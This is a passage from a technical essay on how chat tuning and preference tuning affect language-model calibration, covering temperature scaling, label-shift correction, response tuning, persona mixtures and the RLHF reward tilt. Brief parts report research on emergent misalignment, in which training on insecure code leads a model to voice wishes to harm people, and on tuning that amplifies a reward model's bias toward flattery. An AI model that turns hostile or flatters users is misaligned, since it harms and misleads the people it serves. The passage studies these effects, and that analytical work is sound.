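The base model doesn't have to be the chat model's own. Luo and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o using base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and the ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. Google's Gemma-3-12B, the best calibrated of the three base models, gave the best result. This is useful in practice, but it makes the method weaker evidence about what tuning did to GPT-4o. Gemma's probabilities help because they indicate roughly how often the answers it shares with GPT-4o are right. Any well-calibrated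 model could supply that information, and it can't reveal what probabilities GPT-4o's own base model would have assigned.

### One temperature for how many tasks?

Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature for three tests, while Luo and colleagues used 57 temperatures for a single test. A user of a chat model would want one temperature that works for every task. Three other methods are meant to improve on a single temperature, and the experiments on them also show how far a single temperature carries over from one task to another.

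Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature vary from token to token. They added a layer that uses the chat model's internal state at each position to predict a temperature for the next token. As with a single temperature, the ranking of possible next tokens never changes. They trained the layer on instructions paired with good replies, using a loss that rewarded confidence where the model's top token matched the reply and pushed the model towards a flat distribution elsewhere. They argue that most tokens in a reply are ordinary words and only a few carry the facts, so a single temperature fitted to the average token may suit the important ones badly.

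A second approach is to train the chat model further. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that chat models are overconfident because preference tuning exaggerates preferences. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, tuning can push the model's preference far above 70%. They argue that this tendency spreads to the options in multiple-choice questions. To counter it, they fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, using the ordinary SFT loss.

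Jin and colleagues' method, from August 2026, combines both ideas. It also fine-tunes the chat model, but gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and bias in the loss. An outer loop adjusts these scales and biases to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, while an inner loop keeps the model accurate on the training data. Of the three methods, only Xie and colleagues' recalibrates a finished chat model. The other two change the network's weights, which also changes some of its answers.

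The table compares the ECE of each method with the ECE after scaling with a single temperature fitted on the same kind of data. All the tests use multiple-choice questions.

| Experiment | Data used for fitting | Uncorrected | One temperature | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-2-7B chat | instructions and replies | 29.8% | 27.0% | 12.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | the same question sets | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
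| Xiao and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | other multiple-choice sets | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Jin and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | instructions and replies | 17.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% |

A temperature seems to carry over between tests with the same format. Xiao and colleagues fitted one on three multiple-choice sets and applied it to a fourth, which reduced the error of all four models. On two of them, it did slightly better than their fine-tuning. A temperature fitted on instructions and replies is much less reliable for multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues found that it made two of four models worse, and the three models that Xie and colleagues tested on MMLU improved by only 3 to 5 points. So the right temperature depends on the kind of text as well as the model.

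When Jin and colleagues fitted a single temperature on questions like those in the test, it had the lowest ECE of all the methods on three of their four models. On Tülu 3 8B, its ECE was 2.2%, compared with 17.5% for their own method. Their method did better only when the fitting data differed from the test, and even then it can lower accuracy. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the ECE from 33.5% to 8.2%, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Mistral and Tülu also varied noticeably between training runs.

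The gains from calibration-aware fine-tuning are even less certain. Xiao and colleagues report an ECE of 2.4% for Tülu 3 8B after their fine-tuning and 11.3% with one temperature. A later paper by Jin and colleagues reports 24.1% and 2.2% for the same two methods on the same model. The two papers share four authors. They used somewhat different questions and training settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, so I would not rank the two methods on this evidence.

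The comparison by Xie and colleagues is more consistent, since their layer beat a single temperature on MMLU for all three chat models they tested. But part of the gain probably comes from the loss they used rather than from having many temperatures. When they trained the same layer with two more common losses, the ECE for Llama-2-7B chat was 14.9% and 22.6%, compared with 12.5% for their own loss. The 22.6% is not far below the 27.0% for a single temperature.

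Confidence also appears to depend on the conversation around an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* showed chat models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability of "true" was about 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it. The questions and answers were the same in both versions, so the proportion of correct answers was too. A temperature that makes confidence match this proportion in one version will generally fail to do so in the other. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the ECE by almost 10 points on average, without any fitting.

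### Sharper answers and different answers

One can write the effect of tuning on a choice between two answers as a sum. Let d be the difference between their logits in the base model. The difference in the chat model is then

βd + r,

where β is a common factor for all questions and r is whatever else tuning did to this question. A temperature of β turns the sum into d + r/β. It removes the sharpening completely, but it cannot remove r.

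Suppose the base model slightly prefers A, with d = 0.2, which corresponds to 55% for A. Tuning multiplies d by 2.5 and adds r = −1, which makes it −0.5, so the chat model gives B 62%. A temperature of 2.5 lowers this to 55%, a sensible confidence for a close call, but the answer is still B. If the base model had given A 90%, the same r would not have changed the answer. Tuning should therefore change the answer most often where the base model was nearly undecided, unless r is large.

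Temperature has no effect on accuracy in multiple-choice tests, so any difference in accuracy between a base and a chat model must come from different answers. In the six pairs tested on MMLU, accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points, ranging from 1.5 for Gemma 3 27B to 8.7 for Gemma 3 4B, so at least 4.8% of answers changed on average. The true share is probably higher, because tuning can also replace right answers with wrong ones, or one wrong answer with another. If tuning corrects 10% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points even though 15% of the answers changed.

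Most of the loss of calibration looks like sharpening. The clearest case is Tülu 3 8B on MedMCQA, where the uncorrected ECE was 14.9% after SFT and 25.1% and 25.2% after the two later stages. When Luo and colleagues gave each stage its own temperature, the errors fell to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%, which removed nearly all of the difference between SFT and the later stages.

The Brier score supports this reading. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so lower is better. Unlike ECE, it also penalizes a model whose confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The score was 0.237 after SFT and 0.282 after both DPO and RLVR. With the fitted temperatures, the three scores on this test were nearly the same, at 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. If preference tuning had made the model's confidence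 worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, no temperature could have fixed that, and the DPO and RLVR models would still have scored worse than the SFT model.

Restoring a low ECE with one temperature shows that the chat model's level of confidence is right again, but it doesn't show that the model is a sharpened copy of its base. Two calibrated models can disagree about almost everything. One might be 90% sure of its history answers and 60% sure of its science answers, while the other is 60% sure on history and 90% sure on science. Each is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence. Testing whether the base model's distribution has returned would require comparing the two models question by question.

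The sharpening also seems separable from the behaviour people want from a chat model. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies from their fine-tuned models and the original chat models. It preferred the fine-tuned models' replies between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model, so better calibration on multiple-choice questions came without a clear loss of conversational quality. A temperature is even less likely to cause such a loss, since it never changes the top token.

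On multiple-choice questions, one temperature can undo most of what preference tuning does to confidence, if it is fitted on similar questions. Judging by accuracy, tuning changes the model's answers less than its confidence, but the gain in accuracy comes from those changed answers. This pattern may not hold for open-ended replies, where tuning can change the most likely token at any position and can also make the text less varied.

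## Chat tuning as a change in the prior over responses

Changing the temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it cannot turn a model that repeats questions into one that answers them. Multiplying the probability of every answer by a constant can do this, and since answers are rare in web text and common in chat, it might do much of what chat tuning does. Statisticians use a standard correction of this form for label shift, where classes have become more or less common since a classifier was trained.

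### Correcting a classifier for new class frequencies

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, introduces the problem with a medical study. Researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease and train a classifier on their measurements. In an ordinary clinic, perhaps only 1% of patients have the disease, so the classifier's probabilities of disease are too high there.

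Let p(i|x) be the classifier's probability that a person with measurements x belongs to class i, and p(i) the share of class i in the study. Let q stand for the same quantities in the clinic. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of measurements x among people of class i is

p(x|i) = p(i|x) p(x) / p(i) in the study, and
q(x|i) = q(i|x) q(x) / q(i) in the clinic.

If the disease produces the same measurements in both places, the two left-hand sides are equal. Solving for q(i|x) gives

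q(i|x) = p(i|x) × [q(i) / p(i)] × [p(x) / q(x)].

The last bracket is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The correction therefore multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one. Equivalently, it adds log(q(i)/p(i)) to the logit of class i for every patient, which is vector scaling with all the scales fixed at 1.

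Suppose the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of disease. The ratios are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for disease and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for no disease. The products are 0.016 and 0.396, so after renormalization the chance of disease is 3.9%, and no disease becomes the more likely class. Disease is now the more likely diagnosis only when the classifier's original probability is above 99%.

The correction works only if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This condition would fail if the study recruited people from hospital wards and the clinic mostly saw early, mild cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) contrasts label shift with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input still implies the same probability of disease. Under covariate shift, the original probabilities are already right,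 and the correction would make them wrong.

The classifier must also be calibrated on the study data. If only 60% of the people it assigns an 80% probability of disease have it, the correction still returns 3.9% for such a patient in the clinic, but the true probability is 1.5%.

### Estimating the new frequencies

A clinic may not know how common the disease is. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled patients with expectation–maximization (EM), an iterative procedure:

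1. Start with the class frequencies of the training data.
2. Correct every patient's probabilities using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients, and take the averages as the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

One test of EM used artificial data with two classes and a small neural network trained on equal numbers of each. When one class made up 10% of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7%. Correcting the network's outputs with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies.

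EM takes the classifier's probabilities at face value, so it can go wrong when they are miscalibrated. Lipton and colleagues use only the class that the classifier picks. In their example, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia when the classifier was trained, and in January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Suppose that on labelled data it had flagged half of the patients with pneumonia and 0.05% of the others. If π is the share of patients who now have pneumonia, then

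0.5π + 0.0005(1 − π) = 0.05,

which gives π ≈ 9.9%, almost twice the share that the classifier flags. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns members of each class to every other class. Calibration is unnecessary because the coefficients are simple counts. The classifier does have to flag the two groups at different rates, and every class in the new data must have occurred in the old data. Knowing the new frequencies doesn't repair miscalibrated probabilities for individual patients, so Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier, giving more weight to examples of the classes that have become more common.

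With small samples, the equations can give impossible answers. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, describe a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and assigns every item in a new sample to class 1. The equations then give frequencies of 4/3 for class 1 and −1/3 for class 2. They instead choose the valid frequencies that make the observed decisions most likely, which here are 100% for class 1 and 0% for class 2.

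Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, avoid retraining the classifier by calibrating it on held-out labelled data and then running EM. Temperature scaling alone was often too weak, since the average predicted probability of a class could still differ from its actual frequency. Adding a bias for each class largely removed this difference. Guo and colleagues had found no advantage in such biases, but they measured ECE, which considers only the top answer, whereas EM uses the probabilities of all classes.

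They also set the old frequencies p(i) to the average of the classifier's calibrated predictions instead of counting labels. EM then does not change the frequencies when no shift has occurred. The combination outperformed Lipton and colleagues' method and a later refinement of it on several image datasets.

### Language models with an implicit prior

In zero-shot classification, a language model can sort news into positive and negative without any training on that task. The prior probability of class i, p(i), is unknown because there is no task-specific training set in which to count the classes. It depends on how often the words for each class, and texts similar to those being classified, occurred in pre-training.

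*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by labelling a whole batch at once. The user supplies the expected class frequencies, and the method finds the most probable set of labels with those frequencies. Suppose a model gives classes 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for one item, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Taken separately, both items go to class 2. If the user expects one item of each class, the first item goes to class 1, because its probability of class 1 is higher. Multiplying both items' class 1 probabilities by any number between 1.5 and 9 would give the same labels, so the method in effect finds a suitable weight without knowing the old frequencies. With accurate target frequencies, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.8% on 17 image datasets and 15.9% on four text datasets.

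Another option is to estimate the model's implicit prior by averaging its predictions over unlabelled examples. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this in October 2026 on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over user-defined options. They resampled five labelled datasets to change the class frequencies, then ran EM with the average prediction as the old prior. Over 50 such shifts, Jev's ECE fell by an average of 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The effect on the other three datasets was not statistically significant.

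The gains were small compared with the errors. Even before any shift, Jev's ECE was 9.5% on financial sentiment and 27.9% on hate speech, and recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much further than EM did. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the class frequencies, but a model can have the right average and still be wrong about which examples belong to which class, which fixed class weights can't correct.

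Prior correction also cannot recover a label with probability zero, because zero times any weight is still zero. Jev gave the correct label a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. Its interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, which may explain some of these zeros. The softmax in a language model never gives an exact zero, but an extremely unlikely response needs an extremely large weight to become likely.

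The same correction can be applied to text generation if one token has a clear meaning. Speech recognizers sometimes transcribe fluent sentences from silence, when they should immediately produce the token that ends the text. If silence was rare in training, the label shift correction would be to add a fixed bias to that token's logit. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues tried this on Whisper-small, an OpenAI speech recognizer, in *The Null Token Knows* (2026). Without the bias, the model produced words for 96.2% of clips without speech. A bias of 5, which multiplies the end token's weight by about 148, reduced this to 24.3%, but the model then returned no text for 7.4% of the clips with speech.

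The correction is exact only if the gap between the end token's logit and the highest other logit is a calibrated measure of the odds that there is nothing to transcribe. Borodin and colleagues used the gaps from unmodified models to predict which bias would balance the two kinds of error. The prediction was right for one speech recognizer, close for another and wrong for both translation models they tried. A fixed bias on one token can therefore greatly change a generator's behaviour even when the theory behind it doesn't hold.

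### Answers, further questions and web pages

A chat model's reply is not a class label, but one can sort continuations into kinds. After a question, a base model might write an answer, a further question, or the rest of a web page. If k stands for the kind, the base model's distribution is a mixture:

p(y|x) = Σ p(k|x) p(y|x,k), where the sum runs over kinds.

Suppose chat tuning changes only how common each kind is, and that the prompts and responses within each kind stay as they were. The label-shift correction then gives

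q(y|x) = Σ r(k) p(k|x) p(y|x,k) / Z(x),

where r(k) is the new frequency of kind k divided by the old one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a base model is given a question about the capital of Australia. It answers 5% of the time, generates more questions 60% of the time and writes web-page text 35% of the time. When it does answer, the answer is Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%. Raising the share of answers to 95% without changing that split takes the odds of an answer from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. Canberra's probability rises from 3.5% to 66.5% and Sydney's from 1.5% to 28.5%, so 30% of the answers are still wrong.

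In general, this kind of reweighting leaves the relative probability of any two answers unchanged. It can't make answers more accurate, more polite or longer, except by changing how often the model answers at all. The weights are the same for every prompt. If the base model answered another question only 1% of the time, the same factor of 361 would raise this to 78%. The tuned model should therefore still fail more often on prompts that the base model rarely answered.

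The format of multiple-choice tests makes nearly every continuation an answer, so changing the weights of different kinds of continuation should barely affect the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D. Yet on MMLU, tuning made calibration much worse on average, even with the same plain prompt, and it also changed accuracy. A shift in probability between answers and other text can't explain either effect.

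One could save the account by dividing answers into finer kinds, such as careful and careless ones, and giving each its own weight. But each new kind adds an adjustable parameter, and with one kind per response the account is as uninformative as unrestricted reweighting.

### Training on responses alone

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford experiment on how much a model needs to learn about the link between instructions and responses. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the 1,030 example responses in the LIMA dataset but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the models learned what good responses look like without seeing the instructions they answered. They call this response tuning. They then gave the models ordinary instructions and had a language model compare the replies with those of a model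 tuned on the complete instruction-response pairs, adjusting for the judge model's bias toward long replies.

Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is useful because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pre-training, whereas nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama-2.

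Two further tests ruled out simple explanations. Just under 10% of the LIMA responses begin by rephrasing the instruction, which might have revealed how instructions and responses are related, but removing most of this rephrasing left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. Replacing the "user" and "assistant" markers with the meaningless labels A and B lowered Llama-2's win rate only slightly, to 41.8%.

The base models seem to have already learned which responses go with which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions from another dataset and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, and chance is 50%. Because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token,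 a short response to the wrong instruction can score higher than a long response to the right one. This probably lowers the scores of both base and tuned models.

These results fit label shift if each complete response counts as a class. The correction is then

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × q(y) / p(y),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of a response when the instruction is empty, before and after response tuning. Training on responses alone supplies q(y), and the base model supplies the rest. Suppose a base model asked for a tiramisu recipe gives a further question a probability of 0.98, the recipe 0.019 and a biography of Lincoln 0.001. If response tuning makes both the recipe and the biography 1,000 times as likely relative to the question, their probabilities become 91% and 5%. The boost is the same for both, and the recipe wins because the base model already preferred it for this instruction.

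Label shift is an interpretation of the experiment. Training adjusted the network's weights on empty instructions, and nothing in the loss required the change to carry over to real instructions as a fixed multiplier on each response. Win rates and rankings don't show that it did. A direct test would compare the ratio of tuned to base probabilities for the same responses across many instructions. If label shift is right, the relative probability of any given pair of responses should change by the same factor under every instruction.

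An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently obtained similar results in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using newer base models and three sets of responses. Human raters found 84% of replies acceptable from a response-tuned Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, and 90% from the version with 9 billion. The two models won 37.6% and 40.0% of comparisons against their instruction-tuned counterparts.

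When refusals were also added to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them, the tuned models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on request-response pairs. Raising the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request can make a model refuse selectively if the base model already gives refusals a higher probability after some requests than others. Suppose the odds of a refusal are 1:100 after a request for bomb-making instructions and 1:10,000,000 after one for a pancake recipe. Multiplying both by 10,000 gives odds of 100:1 and 1:1,000, so the model refuses the first request and answers the second.

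Models still learn something from pairs of instructions and responses that they don't learn from responses alone. On instructions with many separate requirements, response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the requirements, while the instruction-tuned version met 77%. When asked for five physics questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets, the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions. Such errors are expected if label shift describes response tuning correctly, because response tuning would then leave the base model's estimate of which response fits an instruction as imprecise as before.

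### A model tuned on poems

Hewitt and colleagues then trained models, each on pairs from a single narrow task. One dataset contained 571 poems, each preceded by an instruction to write a poem with its title. The others contained Python programs, school mathematics problems, recipes and chess games. The table gives the win rates against the same instruction-tuned models as before.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
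|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models, except those trained on chess, followed general instructions much better than the base models, but well below the level of response-tuned models. A model tuned on poems still writes a recipe when asked for one. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry-tuned Llama-2 answered in ordinary prose, and the mathematics-tuned version explained that some names come from Native American tribes.

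A plain shift of the prior toward poems, by contrast, would make the recipe less likely. Suppose the base model's probabilities after the tiramisu request are 98% for a further question, 1.9% for the recipe and 0.1% for a poem about tiramisu. Making poems 1,000 times as likely raises the poem to 50% and lowers the recipe to about 1%. The recipe remains about 52 times less likely than the further question, however large the boost for poems.

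The result is compatible with a shift between broader kinds of text. If training on poems mainly made further questions less likely, by a factor of 1,000, the recipe would rise to 91% in the same example. Training could have this effect because the poems in the training data all came directly after requests for poems, and none was followed by another request. In the paper, a hand-written adapter with three simple rules reached a similar win rate of 24.4%, which offers some support for the idea that crude changes are enough. But the kinds of text in this explanation are chosen after the result is known. Without a way to specify them in advance, one could explain either a recipe or a poem by choosing suitable kinds.

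The chess-tuned models produced almost nothing but chess games, as a simple shift in the prior predicts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, so the model easily learns the first tokens and, once it has written them, continues the game.

Some formatting from the training examples also appears in answers where it doesn't belong. The mathematics examples end with four hash signs and the numerical answer, and the model tuned on them often ended unrelated answers with "####1". The recipe-tuned model began its list of state names with a hyphen, as its training recipes did. The "####1" endings look more like new additions at particular points in a response than like text the base model already produced and tuning made more common. The rest of the reply stays close to an ordinary answer.

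### Characters in place of kinds

A different version of the mixture account could explain the poem result. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a weighted sum of components that behave differently. These components might correspond to sources of training text or to personas (the characters a model can imitate). A prompt containing text typical of one component increases that component's weight. Tuning can also change the weights, but a suitable prompt can increase the weight of any component that tuning has not reduced to zero.

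Any distribution can be split into components, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, so no prediction follows from the mixture alone. Their results also require the components to be distinguishable, meaning that the longer a text from one component gets, the more evidence it provides against the other.

If z stands for a persona and r(z) for the factor by which tuning changes its weight, the formula for kinds carries over, and one can rewrite it as

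q(y|x) = p(y|x) × Σ r(z) p(z|x,y) / Z(x).

The multiplier for a response is the average weight of the personas that could have written it, with each persona counted in proportion to its probability given the prompt and the response. Persona selection in this strict sense therefore reweights whole responses.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) adds a rule for how training changes the weights. If the training data pair a prompt x with a response y, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. This gives an answer to the poem problem. A character who writes a poem on request might do whatever people ask or might write poems regardless of the request. Both would produce the training examples, so more poems written on request would not distinguish between them. The base model's prior therefore determines which character the model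 becomes more like, and helpful people are presumably far more common in its training text than people who answer recipe requests in verse. The rule also fits the chess games, since a list of moves after two players' ratings provides little evidence of anyone's willingness to help.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments, reviewed by Marks and colleagues, that change only the prompts and keep the responses essentially the same. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader change does not appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A correction based only on how common each response has become would predict the same outcome in both cases. The persona account implies that the outcomes should differ, because writing insecure code on request is not evidence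 of malice.

The persona account has the same weakness as the account with kinds: one can usually imagine a character to fit a result. For example, a writer who ends an explanation of state names with "####1" is possible but uncommon in web text. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete their account is. In their version, training both selects and refines the assistant character, so that character may behave in ways that no persona in the base model did. To that extent, their account involves more than reweighting personas.

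*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mixture describes base models well but that instruction-tuned models no longer have such a simple description. The researchers compared seven base models with their tuned versions on dialogues from five collections, asking each model to continue as the human user. The base models' average log loss on the human text was close to their loss on their own samples, as expected of a good model of human text. The tuned models had a much lower loss on their own samples than on the human text.

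Moving most of the weight to one predictable assistant could produce this gap without altering any persona. However, the tuned models had instructions to simulate a user, which should have shifted weight back to human personas if these had survived. Either the short instruction was too weak to restore them, or tuning had changed the personas themselves. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some of the gap may also come from the prompt, because the base models received only the dialogue, without the instruction.

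## Preference tuning as a reweighting of whole responses

The prior correction and the persona account both weight whole responses, but neither determines the weights. In theory, the RLHF training objective does, because it has an exact solution in which a response's weight depends only on its reward.

Let p(y|x) now stand for the reference model, which is the model that preference tuning starts from, and let r(x,y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. The ideal result of tuning is

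q(y|x) = p(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reward tilt.

### Deriving the tilt

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution q that maximizes

J(q) = average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p).

Let q* be the tilt. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives r = β log(q*/p) + β log Z. If one puts this expression in place of the reward in J(q), the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

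J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*).

Only the last term depends on q, and its KL divergence is positive unless q equals q*, so J(q) is highest only at q = q*. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that it also applies to RLVR, where only the source of the reward differs.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reference model has three possible responses: a further question with probability 0.70, a vague answer with probability 0.25 and a clear answer with probability 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the weights exp(reward/β) are about 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing by the total of 2.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

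Although the clear answer has by far the highest reward, the best model gives it less than half the time because of the KL penalty. A model that always gave the clear answer would have a reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log 20, also about 3, so J would be close to zero. J is 0.40 for the untuned model and 0.87 for the tilt.

The clear answer reaches a probability of only 6% with a strong penalty (β = 10), but 99.8% with β = 0.25. With no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or shares it among several that tie. This collapse is undesirable because the model loses variety and might, for example, write the same poem every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

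### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat the evidence as an imagined yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) once the rewards are shifted so that the highest is zero. The tuned model then gives the probability of each response given that the event occurred.

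In the carpet example the shifted rewards are −3, −2 and 0, so the event has probability 0.05 for the further question, 0.14 for the vague answer and 1 for the clear one. One can sample from the tilted distribution without any training by drawing a response from the reference model, keeping it with the corresponding probability, and otherwise drawing again. About 12% of the draws are kept, and these follow the tilted distribution exactly. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering as the simplest method for changing a model's outputs without changing its network.

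So filtering the reference model's own responses could achieve everything an ideally tuned model does, though it may take many draws. If the only response with a high reward has a probability of one in a million, it will take about a million draws to find it.

A prior can also outweigh the evidence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines pairs of responses where the reference model very strongly favors one. Suppose its odds are 99 to 1, but 60% of people prefer the rarer response. Under the usual model of preferences, the rarer response's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 1, the tilt lowers the odds only to 66 to 1, so the response that most people prefer appears 1.5% of the time. A β of 0.081 would raise that to 60%. But on another prompt, where the reference model is evenly split and 60% of people again prefer one response,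 the same β would give that response 99.3%. No single β matches the split in people's preferences on both prompts. The paper shows that replacing the KL divergence with a related penalty doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from the reference model.

The Bayesian reading is partly a choice of words, since evidence normally has a fixed strength, whereas developers choose β. But it usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, as Korbak and colleagues stress. The target need not come from a graded reward. To stop a model from cursing, for example, developers could give every response with a curse word a weight of zero and every other response a weight of one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops this idea into a broader class of methods called distribution matching and treats RLHF as a special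 case.

Korbak and colleagues also list a pattern that their account had not explained. During RLHF training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilt produces this pattern if the rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed. With standard deviation σ, a tilt raises the average reward by σ√(2 × KL). This is consistent with training passing through ever stronger tilts, although other paths could give a similar curve.

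### How DPO uses the same formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid RLHF's separate reward model by solving the tilt for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. However, the standard model of human choices, due to Bradley and Terry, uses only differences between rewards. It gives the probability that people prefer response a to response b as

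1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) is the same for both and drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that the two networks can supply. DPO adjusts q to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible under this formula. Its loss for a single pair is

−log σ( β log [q(chosen)/p(chosen)] − β log [q(rejected)/p(rejected)] ),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

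In the carpet example, the rewards of 3 and 1 mean that people prefer the clear answer to the vague one 88% of the time. The tilt multiplied the clear answer's probability by 8.4 and the vague answer's by 1.14. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. A model trained on enough such judgements, covering all the responses, would therefore learn the same tilt without anyone specifying a reward.

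Rafailov and colleagues prove that this route loses no generality, because any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some tuned model q, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and does not affect the tilt.

### Rewards that act as a prior correction

The reward determines what kind of calibrator the tilt is. If all responses of one kind get the same reward, whatever the prompt, then each kind has a fixed multiplier and the tilt is the prior correction from label shift. However, the reward and β determine the multipliers, rather than a target frequency.

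RLVR with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones has this form. With β = 0.1, a correct response gets a weight of exp(10), about 22,000. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the tuned model would be right 99.6% of the time.

Human preferences are less tidy, but reward models do favor some kinds of response over others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models rely too much on surface features, and traces this to artifacts in their training data. Retraining the reward models on altered pairs, with the response containing the feature marked as worse, reduced their average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9%. The exponential magnifies small biases. If a reward model gives flattering replies a bonus of 0.3 and β is 0.1, their weight is exp(3), or about 20. If 10% of the reference model's replies were flattering, about 69% of the tuned model's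 would be.

An error about a rare kind of response can be worse. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a judge that overrates a few bad responses the starting model almost never produces. If these make up 0.1% of the model's responses, the judge scores them 1 point above good ones, and β is again 0.1, the tilt raises their share to 96%. Checking the judge on 1,000 ordinary responses would turn up only about one of the bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore draw the responses for human review from a distribution that gives more weight to what a tuned model might produce.

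### Typicality bias and temperature

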